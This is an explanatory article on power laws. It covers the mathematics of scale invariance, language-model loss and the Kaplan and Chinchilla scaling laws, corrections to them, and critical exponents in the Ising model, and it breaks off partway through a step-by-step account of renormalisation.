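# Power-law scaling of neural network loss, and why power laws recur across complex systems

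## What a power law is and how a model's loss is measured

A power law is a relation between two quantities in which multiplying the first by a fixed factor always multiplies the second by a fixed factor. Doubling the side of a square multiplies its area by four, whether the side starts at a centimetre or a kilometre. Newton's law of gravitation is also a power law in distance, since doubling the distance between two bodies cuts the force between them to a quarter. Physicists, biologists, economists and linguists have reported power laws in their data, and so have the people who build neural networks, which are programs whose behaviour depends on a very large set of adjustable numbers. Kaplan, McCandlish and colleagues (2020), in *Scaling Laws for Neural Language Models*, found that the prediction error of a language model falls as a power law when the model gets larger, trains on more text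 or uses more computing power. Researchers call such regularities scaling laws. Zhao (2026), in *From Approximation to Emergence*, describes how a developer runs small experiments, fits a curve to the results, and uses it to plan a training run that is too expensive to repeat.

### The formula and the straight line

The general formula is

y = a·x^k

where k is the exponent and a is the coefficient. Taking logarithms of both sides gives log y = log a + k·log x, the equation of a straight line. On a graph with two logarithmic axes, where each equal step means "ten times more" instead of "ten more", a power law is therefore a straight line with slope k. The coefficient moves the line up or down without tilting it. Switching from grams to kilograms changes a and leaves k alone, which is one reason why researchers compare exponents and mostly ignore coefficients.

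When k is negative, y falls as x grows, but it falls slowly if k is close to zero. With k = −0.1, halving y takes 2^10, or about a thousand, times as much x, and halving it again takes another factor of a thousand.

It is easy to mix up power laws with exponentials and logarithms. This table doubles x from each row to the next.

| x | Power law, y = x² | Exponential, y = 2^x | Logarithm, y = log₂ x |
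|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 2 | 0 |
| 2 | 4 | 4 | 1 |
| 4 | 16 | 16 | 2 |
| 8 | 64 | 256 | 3 |
| 16 | 256 | 65,536 | 4 |

Doubling x multiplies the power law by four, adds one to the logarithm, and squares the exponential. Adding one to x always doubles the exponential. An exponential plots as a straight line when only the vertical axis is logarithmic, and a logarithm plots as one when only the horizontal axis is.

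Over a short range, a power law with a small exponent can be hard to distinguish from a logarithmic curve, so claims about such power laws need data spanning many factors of ten. As x grows from 1 to 10, the power law x^−0.05 falls from 1 to 0.891, while the logarithmic curve 1 − 0.05·ln x falls from 1 to 0.885, a difference few experiments could detect. When x reaches one million, the two values are 0.50 and 0.31.

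### Why a relation without a scale must be a power law

Many quantities have a typical size. Newman notes in *Power laws, Pareto distributions and Zipf's law* that most adults are about 180 cm tall, and that the tallest man on record was only 4.8 times as tall as the shortest. But the populations of American towns and cities range from 52 people to 8 million, a ratio of more than 150,000, with no typical value.

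To say that a relation has no characteristic scale is to say that it looks the same over any stretch of x. In symbols, for every factor c,

f(cx) = g(c)·f(x)

where g depends on the factor and not on where x started. Newman's illustration is computer files: suppose that 2-kilobyte files are a quarter as common as 1-kilobyte files, and that 2-megabyte files are likewise a quarter as common as 1-megabyte files. Only a power law can behave like this for every c. The proof takes a few lines, for any f that is positive and smooth:

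1. Put x = 1. Then f(c) = g(c)·f(1), so g(c) = f(c)/f(1), and the condition becomes f(cx) = f(c)·f(x)/f(1).
2. Differentiate both sides with respect to c and then set c = 1. This gives x·f′(x) = k·f(x), where k is the constant f′(1)/f(1).
3. Divide by x·f(x) to get f′(x)/f(x) = k/x, and integrate: ln f(x) = k·ln x + ln a. Hence f(x) = a·x^k, with a = f(1).

An exponential fails the test. A radioactive isotope has a half-life, and that half-life is a characteristic time.

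The argument partly explains why the same formula appears in unrelated fields, since anything without a scale must follow it. But it doesn't determine k or explain why a particular system would lack a scale. Real systems can also meet this condition only over a limited range. A town's population, for example, can't be smaller than one person or larger than the population of its country.

### Two different things called power laws

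Cities show both, and *Statistical Laws in Complex Systems* (Altmann, 2024) opens with the pair. In 1913 the physicist Felix Auerbach ranked German cities by population and noticed that the city at rank r had roughly 1/r of the population of the largest. By this rule Dresden, ranked sixth, should have had a sixth of Berlin's population; the actual ratio was 1 to 6.22. Auerbach's rule describes how a single quantity varies across many items. The distribution is heavy-tailed, meaning that rare, very large items account for much of the total. Newman estimates that the largest 10% of US cities house about 60% of the population.

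Altmann's other example plots the economic output of US cities against their population. The points lie near a power law with exponent 1.12, so a city with twice the people has about 2.17 times the output. This is a scaling relation, which links two measured quantities but does not show how many large cities there are. Newman's review covers only distributions, so it leaves out gravity and the relations between body size and physiology.

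The same data can give a distribution different exponents depending on how they are graphed. Auerbach's rule has an exponent of −1 on a graph of population against rank, but −2 on a graph of how common each population size is.

A heavy-tailed distribution does not by itself imply a scaling relation. If the outputs of cities were shuffled among them at random, the distributions of output and population would stay the same, but the relation between a city's population and its output would disappear.

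With further assumptions, power-law distributions can be linked to scaling relations. Gomez-Lievano and colleagues derived such a link for homicides and population. If both quantities have power-law tails, a scaling relation already joins them, and the scatter around it is log-normal (bell-shaped on a logarithmic axis) and equally wide everywhere, then the exponent of the relation is (α₁ − 1)/(α₂ − 1). Here α₁ and α₂ are the exponents of the population and homicide distributions, with their minus signs dropped. *Empirical analysis on the connection between power-law distributions and allometries for urban indicators* (Alves, Ribeiro and colleagues, 2014) compared this formula with fitted exponents for pairs of 12 indicators, such as unemployment and illiteracy, in 2,862 Brazilian cities. The formula worked well for the roughly 70% of pairs with a correlation above 0.5, and worse as the correlation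 weakened.

A power-law relation between two variables can also give one of them a heavy-tailed distribution. Newman shows that if y fluctuates around zero and x = 1/y, then x has a heavy tail even if y does not, because values of y near zero become very large values of x.

So the link between a heavy-tailed distribution and a scaling relation has to be shown in each case. For language models, an argument has to connect the heavy-tailed distribution of word frequencies to the scaling relation that describes how a model's error falls.

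### What a language model's loss measures

A language model processes text as a sequence of tokens, which are whole words or pieces of words. Kaplan and colleagues' training text had 16.2 billion words, or 22.9 billion tokens (about 1.4 per word), from a vocabulary of 50,257 tokens. In next-token prediction, the model uses the tokens so far to compute the probability that each token in the vocabulary comes next.

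The score for one prediction is −ln p, in units called nats, where p is the probability that the model gave to the token that actually came next. The cross-entropy loss, or simply the loss, is the average of this score over a large body of text that the model did not train on, and a lower loss means better predictions.

Suppose a model is given the words "The ship sailed into the" and assigns the next word a probability of 1/4 for "harbour", 1/4 for "port" and 1/2 for "night". If the next word in the text is "harbour", a single token, the model's loss on it is −ln(1/4) = 1.39 nats. The loss would have been 0.69 if the model had given "harbour" a probability of 1/2, and zero if it had given it a probability of 1. At a probability of 1/1000 the loss would have been 6.9, so a model that nearly rules out the right word has a high loss.

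Perplexity is e raised to the power of the loss, so some papers call the loss log-perplexity. A loss of 1.39 nats is a perplexity of 4, the uncertainty of a guess among four equally likely words. A model that spread its probability evenly over the vocabulary of 50,257 tokens would have a perplexity of 50,257 and a loss of 10.8. Developers split text into tokens differently, so losses per token are comparable only between models that share a vocabulary and a test text.

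### Parameters, tokens and compute

A network's parameters are its adjustable numbers, and N is the number of them. In pretraining, the first stage of training, the model predicts successive tokens in a large body of text, and the training algorithm slightly adjusts every parameter in the direction that lowers the loss. Later stages can include reinforcement learning, which rewards the model for succeeding at tasks, but scaling laws for loss mostly concern pretraining. D is the number of tokens the model trains on, and C is the training compute, the total number of arithmetic operations.

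For a standard language model, C is roughly 6·N·D, and Kaplan and colleagues explain where the 6 comes from. To make a prediction, the network multiplies each parameter by an incoming number and adds the product to a running sum, which takes two operations per parameter per token. The algorithm then works backwards through the network to find out how to change each parameter. This takes about twice as many operations, bringing the total to about six for each of N parameters and each of D tokens.

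*Training Compute-Optimal Large Language Models* (Hoffmann, Borgeaud and colleagues, 2022) describes Chinchilla, a model with 70 billion parameters trained on 1.4 trillion tokens. The formula gives 6 × (70 × 10⁹) × (1.4 × 10¹²), or about 5.9 × 10²³ operations. It leaves out some operations, notably part of the work of comparing each token with earlier ones, which grows with the length of the text the model takes in at once. Hoffmann and colleagues also counted the operations in full for six models of 73 million to 6.8 billion parameters, and the full counts were between 0.99 and 1.10 times the formula's estimates.

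### The part of the loss that no model can remove

In the ship example, suppose that writers who start with those five words continue with "harbour" half the time, "port" a quarter of the time and "night" a quarter of the time. The best possible predictor gives exactly these probabilities, and its average loss is still 1.04 nats because writers choose different words. This minimum is the entropy of the next word, and it is the irreducible loss. The model above, which put half its probability on "night", has an average loss of 1.21 nats. The extra 0.17 nats is its reducible loss, which information theorists call the Kullback–Leibler divergence between the true probabilities and the model's.

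*Limits of Reliability and Scaling in Language Models* (2026) splits any model's loss exactly into entropy plus divergence, and only the divergence depends on the model. The entropy is the floor on the loss, and it depends on how much preceding text the model sees. More context never raises the entropy of the next token, a fact that *Deriving Neural Scaling Laws from the statistics of natural language* (2026) builds on. For example, a reader who knew that the voyage took place in a storm at midnight would find "night" less surprising.

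For real text nobody knows the true probabilities, so researchers estimate the floor by fitting a curve. Henighan, Kaplan and colleagues (2020), in *Scaling Laws for Autoregressive Generative Modeling*, used

L(x) = L∞ + (x₀/x)^α

where x is parameters, compute or data, L∞ is the irreducible loss, and the second term is a power law with exponent −α. Reading L∞ as the entropy of the data rests on an assumption, which they state: that an infinitely large network with unlimited data would model the data perfectly. For tiny images of 8 by 8 pixels the approach looked solid, with a floor of 3.12 nats per token from the fit to parameters and 3.13 from the fit to compute. For language they could not get a meaningful estimate at all. Two years later Hoffmann and colleagues fitted a floor of 1.69 nats per token for their own text, equivalent to a perplexity of about 5.4. That number is an extrapolation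 to models that nobody has built.

Fitting a power law to the total loss without accounting for the floor also gives the wrong exponent, and one that changes with the range of the data. Suppose the reducible loss falls from 1 to 0.1 as compute grows a hundredfold, an exponent of −0.5, and the floor is 2. The total loss then falls from 3 to 2.1, and a straight line through those two points on logarithmic axes has a slope of only −0.08. Over the next hundredfold increase, the total falls from 2.1 to 2.01 and the slope is about −0.01. Only the reducible loss can be a true power law here, because the floor introduces a characteristic scale, the amount of compute at which the reducible loss equals the floor. Kaplan and colleagues fitted their curves without a floor and noted that the loss would have to flatten out eventually.

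### What to ask of each case

A straight line on logarithmic axes is weak evidence of what produced it. Newman reports the conventional view that many different mechanisms produce power laws, and Zhao likewise warns that a curve fitted to neural network results does not identify the mechanism behind them. Lavie, Levi and Kahn (2026) point out in *Statistical Properties of Training & Generalization* that exponents for neural networks can change with how a network learns or how its data is prepared, and that the power-law form may itself be an artefact of fits with too little freedom.

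The same three questions apply to power laws in magnets, animals, cities, solar panels and language models. The first is what produces the power law. The second is whether the exponent follows from something that can be measured separately, such as the number of dimensions of a space, or is known only from a fit. The third is where the straight line stops.

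## How language-model loss falls with parameters, data and compute

Researchers plotted the error of learning programs against the amount of training data long before large language models existed. *On the origin of neural scaling laws* (Barkeshli, Alfarano and Gromov, 2026) begins its list of such work with a 1993 paper by Cortes and colleagues. Much of the theory predicted that error would fall steeply as data increased. When a program estimates the bias of a weighted coin by counting heads, its error falls as the number of tosses to the power −0.5, so halving the error takes four times as many tosses. Many theoretical results for neural networks also gave exponents of −0.5 or −1.

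Hestness, Narang and colleagues at Baidu (2017), in *Deep Learning Scaling is Predictable, Empirically*, measured much shallower curves. They trained networks for translation, language modelling, image classification and speech recognition, roughly doubling the training data at each step and searching for the best network each time. The experiments took about 50 years of processor time. The error fell as a power law in all four areas, but with exponents between −0.07 and −0.35, which no theory explained. Better network designs lowered the coefficient but did not change the exponent, which suggests that the exponent depends more on the task than on the network.

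Their translation experiments also showed that the exponent depends on whether the network grows with the data. With the network fixed at 17 or 48 million parameters, the error followed a power law plus a constant, with exponents of −0.36 and −0.30, and levelled off as the network ran out of capacity. When the network grew with the data, the exponent was only about −0.13.

### Kaplan and colleagues' three power laws

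Kaplan and colleagues, most of them at OpenAI, varied model size, the amount of training text and compute in one set of experiments. They used the transformer, the network design behind most large language models, and trained it on web pages linked in upvoted Reddit posts. The models ranged from 768 parameters to 1.5 billion, and the training sets from 22 million tokens to 23 billion. These parameter counts exclude the embedding, a table that converts each token in the vocabulary into a list of numbers, and this exclusion later turned out to matter.

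They found a power law for each of the three quantities, provided the other two were not limiting performance. Papers on language models usually drop the minus sign, so an exponent of 0.076 means the loss is proportional to N^−0.076.

| What grows | Exponent | Fall in loss from a tenfold increase | Range covered |
|---|---|---|---|
| Parameters | 0.076 | 16% | six factors of ten |
| Training tokens | 0.095 | 20% | more than two factors of ten |
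| Compute | 0.050 | 11% | eight factors of ten |

Kaplan and colleagues adjusted the compute exponent for batch size. Most of their runs processed about half a million tokens per parameter update, which wastes compute on small models. The raw exponent was 0.057. They then estimated the minimum compute each run would have needed with smaller batches, and got 0.050.

The shape of the network hardly affected the loss. A model with 6 wide layers came within 3% of the loss of a model with 48 narrower ones. The loss on books and Wikipedia, which the models had not trained on, fell in parallel with the loss on web pages.

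To describe models that are short of both parameters and text, they combined two of the power laws in one formula:

L(N, D) = [(N_c/N)^(α_N/α_D) + D_c/D]^α_D

Here α_N and α_D are the exponents for parameters and data, and N_c and D_c are fitted constants. The formula reduces to the power law in N when text is unlimited, because the term D_c/D vanishes, and to the power law in D when the model is unlimited. Between these limits the larger term dominates, so adding parameters barely lowers the loss of a model trained on too little text. The formula fitted well except on the smallest training set. It implies that a model eight times larger needs only about five times as much text to avoid a penalty from overfitting, that is, from learning peculiarities of the training text that don't carry over to other text.

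A developer with a fixed amount of compute has to choose between a larger model and more text. Kaplan and colleagues found that large models reach a given loss after fewer tokens than small ones, and concluded that most new compute should go into size. By their estimate, the best model size N grows as C^0.73 and the best amount of data D only as C^0.27. Ten times the compute would then go to a model about 5.4 times larger, trained on 1.9 times as much text. They also advised stopping training early, when the loss was still about 10% above the level the model would eventually reach. Developers largely followed this advice. OpenAI's GPT-3 had 175 billion parameters and DeepMind's Gopher had 280 billion, and both trained on about 300 billion tokens, less than two per parameter.

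Kaplan and colleagues noticed that their trends could not all continue. If training data D grows with compute C as C^0.27, and the loss can fall no faster than D^−0.095, then it can fall no faster than about C^−0.03. But their compute trend had the loss falling faster, as C^−0.05. They calculated that the two trends would cross near a trillion parameters, a trillion tokens and 10,000 petaflop-days of compute (about 8.6 × 10²³ operations), give or take a factor of ten. Chinchilla's training run came close to that amount of compute two years later. At the crossing the loss would be about 1.7 nats per token, which they conjectured might be the entropy of language. The match with the floor of 1.69 that Hoffmann and colleagues later fitted means little, because the two teams used different texts and vocabularies.

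Later in 2020 Henighan and colleagues found similar curves for images, video and mathematical problems. The form is therefore not peculiar to language.

### The Chinchilla experiments

Hoffmann and colleagues, at DeepMind, returned to the choice between size and text with more than 400 models, from 70 million to 16 billion parameters, trained on 5 to 500 billion tokens. They estimated the best split in three ways:

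- They trained each size of model for four different lengths of time, and picked out the model with the lowest loss at each of 1,500 levels of compute. The best N grew as C^0.50.
- They fixed nine compute budgets and varied the size of the model within each. A graph of loss against size then has a valley, because small models lack capacity and large ones see too little text before the compute runs out. The bottoms of the valleys gave C^0.49.
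- They fitted a formula to all the final losses, which gave C^0.46.

The formula is

L(N, D) = E + A/N^α + B/D^β

with E = 1.69, A = 406.4, B = 410.7, α = 0.34 and β = 0.28. E is the irreducible loss, A/N^α is the penalty for having a finite number of parameters, and B/D^β is the penalty for training on a finite amount of text. Unlike Kaplan and colleagues' formula, it has a floor, and it treats the two penalties as independent of each other. Theory for simpler cases suggested an exponent of 1/2 in both terms. The measured values were smaller, as they had been for Hestness and colleagues, and they are known only from the fit.

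All three methods implied that Gopher was far too large for its compute budget, and that a model of 40 to 70 billion parameters would have been better. Hoffmann and colleagues tested this by training Chinchilla, a model with 70 billion parameters, with about the same compute as Gopher but on more than four times as much text. Chinchilla had the lower loss on all 19 parts of a large collection of test texts. On MMLU, a set of multiple-choice exams in 57 subjects, it answered 67.6% of questions correctly, compared with Gopher's 60.0%. It also did better than Gopher on 58 of 62 tasks from the BIG-bench benchmark.

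This was a good test because the prediction came before the expensive run, but a single comparison can't determine an exponent precisely. Chinchilla also used a better optimiser (the algorithm that adjusts the parameters) and a slightly different mixture of text than Gopher, and its larger training set may have contained more of the test material. These differences probably don't explain the whole gap, since Chinchilla performed better with a quarter of the parameters.

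### Deriving the best split

For a given C, the problem is to find the lowest loss among all pairs of N and D for which 6ND = C.

1. Substitute D = C/(6N) into the formula. This gives L = E + A·N^−α + B·(6N/C)^β. A larger N shrinks the penalty for size and raises the penalty for text.
2. Differentiate with respect to N, set the result to zero and multiply by N. This gives α·A/N^α = β·B/D^β. One per cent more parameters costs as much compute as one per cent more tokens, so at the best split both must lower the loss by the same amount.
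3. Solve for N. This gives N^(α+β) = (αA/βB)·(C/6)^β, so N ∝ C^(β/(α+β)). Since D = C/(6N), it follows that D ∝ C^(α/(α+β)).
4. By step 2, the two penalties stay in a fixed ratio as compute grows. The whole reducible loss therefore shrinks at the same rate as N^−α, which gives L − E ∝ C^(−αβ/(α+β)).

If α and β are equal, N and D both grow as the square root of compute, so the number of tokens per parameter stays constant. With Hoffmann and colleagues' values, N grows roughly as C^0.46 and the reducible loss falls as C^−0.154.

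The compute exponent is smaller than both α and β because extra compute must be split between parameters and tokens. Halving the loss term for model size takes 2^(1/0.34), or about 7.7, times as many parameters, and halving the term for data takes 2^(1/0.28), or about 11.9, times as many tokens. Compute scales with the product of parameters and tokens, so halving the reducible loss takes roughly 90 times the compute.

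### A million times the compute, or ninety

Under Kaplan and colleagues' exponent, the loss is proportional to C^−0.05, so halving it takes 2^20, or about a million, times as much compute. This differs from the factor of ninety mostly because it applies to the total loss, most of which may be the entropy of the text, while the factor of ninety applies only to the part that a better model could remove.

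If a model has a loss of 2.5 nats and the floor is 1.69, its reducible loss is 0.81. With 90 times the compute, the formula with a floor gives a loss of about 2.10, and the power law without one gives 2.00. These are close enough that a researcher with noisy data might accept either. After another factor of 90, the formula with a floor gives 1.89, and the pure power law gives 1.59, which is impossible because it is below the floor. For the same reason, no amount of compute could halve the total loss to 1.25.

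A fit without a floor also understates the exponent, by an amount that is easy to calculate. If the reducible loss falls as C^−γ, the slope of the total loss on logarithmic axes is

−γ·(L − E)/L

which is the true exponent times the reducible share of the loss. At a loss of 2.5 that share is about a third, so an exponent of 0.154 looks like 0.05. Barkeshli and colleagues met the problem in their own fits, for parameters and for data separately, where leaving out the irreducible loss could understate an exponent more than twofold.

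So it is a mistake to compare exponents from two papers without checking whether both fits include a floor. A small exponent for the total loss also doesn't show that extra compute achieves almost nothing. Neither exponent measures how useful a given fall in reducible loss is in practice.

### Errors in the Chinchilla fit

Hoffmann and colleagues' formula gave a slightly different result from their other two methods. Besiroglu, Erdil and colleagues at Epoch AI found out why in *Chinchilla Scaling* (2024). They did not have the original data, so they used a published graph of the training runs, reading each model's size and compute from the position of its dot and its loss from the dot's colour. They then fitted the same formula to 240 of the runs.

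| | Hoffmann and colleagues | Besiroglu and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| Parameter exponent α | 0.34 | 0.35 |
| Data exponent β | 0.28 | 0.37 |
| Irreducible loss E | 1.69 | 1.82 |
| Best N grows as | C^0.46 | C^0.51 |
| Reducible loss falls as | C^−0.155 | C^−0.178 |
| Compute needed to halve the reducible loss | about 90 times | about 50 times |

The original fit had two problems. The fitting program stopped too early because the team had averaged the errors over the runs instead of adding them up, as one of the lead authors confirmed. The published paper also rounded β from 0.2849 to 0.28, which at 100 billion tokens raises the part of the predicted loss due to limited training text by about 13%. The early stop explained the implausibly narrow error bars. Hoffmann and colleagues had given the exponent for N as between 0.454 and 0.455, a precision that would have required some 600,000 training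 runs.

Reading losses from the colours of dots is crude, accurate to about 0.01 nats, but the correction is convincing because it brings the formula into line with the other two methods. The original constants implied that the best ratio was about 70 tokens per parameter, while the new ones imply about 20, the ratio used to train Chinchilla.

By the refitted formula, Gopher was trained on too little text for its size. Its limited number of parameters adds 0.05 nats to its loss, and its limited training text adds 0.13. For Chinchilla the two amounts are nearly equal, at 0.08 and 0.075 nats, and their sum is about 14% lower than Gopher's.

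The irreducible loss E is much less certain than the best split of compute between model size and data. The two estimates of E differ by 0.12 nats, which is most of the reducible loss that the refitted formula assigns to Chinchilla. The fits therefore give only a rough idea of how close a model is to perfect prediction.

### Why Kaplan and Hoffmann disagreed

Over a thousandfold increase in compute, N ∝ C^0.73 makes the model about 155 times larger, while N ∝ C^0.50 makes it about 32 times larger. Hoffmann and colleagues attributed the difference to the learning rate, which sets how far each update moves the parameters. Developers usually lower it gradually during training. Kaplan and colleagues had planned this decline for runs of about 130 billion tokens but read off losses from much earlier points, when the rate was still high.

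Porian, Wortsman and colleagues (2024), in *Resolving Discrepancies in Compute-Optimal Scaling of Language Models*, tested this explanation in over 900 training runs with models of 5 to 901 million parameters. Using two collections of web text, they reproduced the older result and then changed the method one piece at a time. The table gives the exponent for the best N after each change. It starts near 0.88, Kaplan and colleagues' value before they adjusted for batch size and got 0.73.

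| Method | OpenWebText2 | RefinedWeb |
|---|---|---|
| Kaplan and colleagues' method | 0.864 | 0.835 |
| Also count the work of the final layer | 0.699 | 0.706 |
| Also shorten the warm-up | 0.603 | 0.602 |
| Also fit the learning-rate decline to each run | 0.574 | 0.571 |
| Tune the optimiser for each size, with a constant learning rate | 0.518 | 0.497 |

Hoffmann and colleagues suspected that the learning-rate decline explained the difference in the exponent, but it accounts for only about 0.03 of it. In the last row, the learning rate does not decline, and the exponent is still near 0.5.

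The largest change comes from the final layer, which turns the network's internal numbers into a probability for every token in the vocabulary. Leaving this layer out undercounts the size and compute of the smallest models by about 90%, but it matters much less for large models, where the layer is a small part of the total computation.

Kaplan and colleagues trained models of every size with the same warm-up, a period at the start of training when the learning rate rises from zero. It lasted about 1.6 billion tokens, which was longer than the ideal training run for small models on small compute budgets, so these models had to train on more text than they needed. This inflated the estimate of how much text small models need and made that need seem to grow too slowly with compute. The study therefore overestimated how fast the best model size grows with compute.

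Pearce and Song (2024), in *Reconciling Kaplan and Chinchilla Scaling Laws*, reached a similar conclusion mostly with algebra. As a model grows, its embedding grows more slowly than the rest, roughly as the cube root of the number of other parameters. Doubling the total therefore more than doubles the part that Kaplan and colleagues counted, which makes the exponent too high. In models with fewer than about ten million non-embedding parameters, the embedding is more than half of the total. Pearce and Song applied Kaplan and colleagues' way of counting to the Chinchilla formula, over the same range of model sizes, and got exponents of 0.74 to 0.78. Counted this way, the relation only approximates a power law over a limited range.

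They checked this on five tiny models of 0.8 to 4.6 million parameters. The exponent was 0.49 with every parameter counted and 0.74 without the embedding. They also generated losses from the Chinchilla formula, counted compute as Kaplan and colleagues did, and fitted a power law without a floor. Its exponent was 0.066 to 0.069, not far from the 0.057 that Kaplan and colleagues measured. So a single curve can produce both teams' results.

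The two explanations partly overlap. Pearce and Song did not examine the warm-up, and they started from the adjusted exponent of 0.73, while Porian and colleagues started from the raw one. Porian and colleagues used about a thousand times more compute, so their breakdown of the causes deserves more weight. Both teams found that the counting method mattered most. Henighan and colleagues' work on other kinds of data agreed with the exponent of 0.73, but this does not show that the older advice was right because, as Porian and colleagues point out, that work had the same undercounting and long warm-up.

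An exponent of 0.5 also removes most of the contradiction that Kaplan and colleagues found in their trends. If the amount of training text grows as C^0.5, the lowest loss it allows falls as C^−0.048, almost as fast as the loss in their compute trend.

Kaplan and colleagues' results show that a straight line can fit closely over many orders of magnitude even when part of its slope comes from an accounting choice. They left the embedding out of their counts, which was sensible because it put models of different depths on a single line, but the choice matters only for small models. Porian and colleagues suspect that two of the errors cancelled in the graph of loss against compute, since long warm-ups and large batches made small models look worse while the undercounting made them seem to use less compute.

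### What is settled and what is still open

Language-model loss falls smoothly, roughly as a power law above a floor, and this is about as well established as any finding about neural networks. Barkeshli and colleagues compared power laws with exponential curves, including a floor in both. The power laws had squared errors 50 to 100 times smaller for the dependence on data, and usually 5 to 100 times smaller for parameters. Small experiments can also forecast the results of much larger ones. Porian and colleagues used experiments with less than a thousandth of Chinchilla's compute to estimate the best model size for its budget, and came within 15% of Chinchilla's actual size. OpenAI forecast the final loss of GPT-4 from much smaller runs.

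Kaplan and colleagues' advice to put most new compute into larger models is wrong, at least for standard models trained on fresh text. The evidence against it includes one team's results from three methods, a corrected refit, two separate explanations of the old result, and a head-to-head test.

Li, Zheng and colleagues (2025), in *Predictable Scale*, trained about 1,000 models and measured how much the loss fell each time they multiplied the amount of training text, D, by √2. The fall depended on model size, N. Under the Chinchilla formula it should not, because the term for training text contains only D. Their own formula, Farseer, keeps a power law in D but lets its exponent and coefficient change with N.

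The Farseer and Chinchilla formulas were both fitted to smaller runs and then used to forecast larger ones, including a model with 25 billion parameters. The average error was 0.50% for Farseer and 2.68% for Chinchilla. Farseer has nine adjustable constants and Chinchilla has five, so Farseer could fit the original data more closely without being better at prediction. Its lower error on runs outside that data is evidence that it does predict better.

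Under Farseer, the best number of tokens per parameter rises with compute, and the usual ratio of 20 holds only for budgets around 10²⁰ to 10²¹ operations. Hoffmann and colleagues had seen a hint of this, as their trend for the best model size bent slightly downwards at high compute. They warned that they might still be overestimating how large models should be.

Barkeshli and colleagues argue that the Chinchilla formula has little theoretical basis and often fits badly. They prefer to interpolate between measured losses with a small neural network, which fits better but lacks the short derivation above and gives no particular reason to trust forecasts far beyond the data. Liu and Gore (2026), in *Neural Scaling Universality*, fit both the Chinchilla and the Farseer data with α and β set to 1/3, which makes the reducible loss fall as C^(−1/6). These different descriptions all fit reasonably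 well, so the data constrain the exponents only loosely. The Chinchilla fits and Liu and Gore's value all put the compute exponent for the reducible loss between 0.15 and 0.18.

According to Pearce and Song, Bi and colleagues at DeepSeek found that cleaner training text favours somewhat larger models. Porian and colleagues did not see this on one of the same datasets, and suspect that Bi and colleagues had trained on some of the text more than once.

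The compute-optimal split gives the lowest loss for a fixed training budget, but it does not account for the cost of running the model afterwards, which is lower for a small model. As *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) explains, many developers therefore now train small models on far more than 20 tokens per parameter. They accept a higher loss than the same training compute could have achieved in exchange for a model that is cheaper to run.

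## Why different materials share exponents near a critical point

The language model exponents in the last section all come from fitting curves. For magnets and fluids near a critical point, physicists can calculate the exponents from theory, and the results agree with measurements to within a few per cent.

A magnet loses its magnetism when it gets hot enough, at about 770 °C for iron. Below that temperature the magnetic moments of the atoms, called spins, mostly line up, and above it they point in random directions. The magnetisation shrinks smoothly to zero as the temperature rises to this point. Water behaves similarly under high pressure. At sea level, boiling water turns abruptly into vapour about 1,600 times less dense. At higher pressures the densities of the liquid and vapour are closer together, and at 374 °C and 218 atmospheres they become equal, so liquid and gas are no longer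 distinct. Pierre Curie pointed out the analogy between magnets and fluids in 1895 (Ising, Folk and colleagues, 2017, *The Fate of Ernst Ising and the Fate of his Model*).

The temperature at which the difference vanishes is the critical temperature, T_c. The quantity that vanishes there is the order parameter: the magnetisation of a magnet, or the difference in density between a liquid and its vapour. If t = (T − T_c)/T_c is the relative distance from the critical temperature, then just below it

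order parameter = A·(−t)^β

where A is a coefficient and β is a critical exponent (it has nothing to do with the β in the Chinchilla formula). For many magnets and fluids β is about 0.33, so the order parameter roughly halves when the temperature moves from 1% below T_c to 0.1% below it.

The correlation length is the typical distance over which fluctuations in the material are related. In a magnet just above T_c, for example, spins align in temporary patches, and the correlation length is roughly the size of the largest patches. The correlation length grows as |t|^−ν, where ν is another critical exponent, and becomes infinite at T_c. The material then has patches of every size and no characteristic scale, so its properties follow power laws.

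### The Ising model and the mean-field prediction

Wilhelm Lenz proposed a simple model of a magnet in 1920, and his student Ernst Ising solved it for a one-dimensional chain in 1924. Each site of a lattice has a spin of +1 or −1. A pair of neighbouring spins has energy −J if they match and +J if they differ. Neighbouring spins therefore tend to match at low temperatures. High temperatures favour disorder because there are far more disordered arrangements than ordered ones. The model can also represent a fluid, with +1 for a small cell that contains a molecule and −1 for an empty one.

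The simplest way to estimate β is mean-field theory, which replaces the neighbours of each spin with their average:

1. If the average spin is m and each spin has z neighbours, a spin experiences a total pull of zJm. Its own average is then tanh(zJm/T), with T measured in units of energy.
2. All spins are alike, so m = tanh(zJm/T). This has a non-zero solution only below T_c = zJ.
3. Near T_c, m is small, and tanh x is approximately x − x³/3. Solving for m gives m² ≈ 3(−t), so m is proportional to (−t)^½.

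The prediction is β = 1/2 for every lattice in every number of dimensions. Experiments contradicted it for decades before physicists gave it up. In 1945, E. A. Guggenheim compared seven fluids and found that an exponent of 1/3 fitted reasonably well and 1/2 did not (Kadanoff, 2010, *Theories of Matter*).

Exact mathematics also contradicted it. Lars Onsager solved the two-dimensional Ising model in 1944 and announced a formula for its magnetisation in 1948. C. N. Yang published the first derivation of the formula, which gives β = 1/8, in 1952. No one has solved the three-dimensional model exactly (Yuan, 2026, *Critical Ising Model on the Periodic Cubic Lattice (ℤ/Lℤ)³*), but physicists know its exponents very accurately. Chang, Dommes and colleagues (2024), in *Bootstrapping the 3d Ising Stress Tensor*, used consistency conditions that any scale-invariant system of this kind should satisfy,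 and found ν = 0.62997097, with an uncertainty only in the last two digits. Random simulations of spins, which use quite different methods, give 0.62998. The corresponding value of β is 0.3264.

| System | β |
|---|---|
| Mean-field theory | 0.5 |
| Three-dimensional Ising model, calculated | 0.3264 |
| Fluids at the liquid–vapour critical point, measured | 0.324 and 0.341 |
| Magnets with one preferred axis, measured | 0.315, 0.325 and 0.331 |
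| Two-dimensional Ising model, exact | 0.125 |
| Layer of iron one atom thick, measured | 0.13 |

The measurements for fluids and three-dimensional magnets come from a survey in *Improved high-temperature expansion and critical equation of state of three-dimensional Ising-like systems*. They are less precise than the calculations, and some differ from each other by more than their stated errors. Older experiments on mixtures of two liquids also gave values of β that were somewhat too high, according to *Optical Studies of the coexistence curve of the n-heptane+nitrobenzene mixture*, and experiments agreed with theory only after about 1980. But no measurement in the table for a three-dimensional material is close to 1/2 or 1/8.

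### Renormalisation, step by step

Mean-field theory fails because it ignores the patches. Near T_c, fluctuations on every scale swamp the average, so a better theory has to deal with all the scales. In 1966 Leo Kadanoff proposed doing this one scale at a time:

1. Group the spins into blocks. On a square lattice of 81 spins, blocks of three by three give nine blocks.
2. Replace each block with a single spin that has the sign of the majority.
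3. Rescale the picture so that neighbouring blocks are one lattice spacing apart. Measured in lattice spacings, the correlation length is now a third of what it was.
4. Work out how strongly the new spins must interact to give the same large-scale behaviour as the old ones.
5. Repeat with the new spins.

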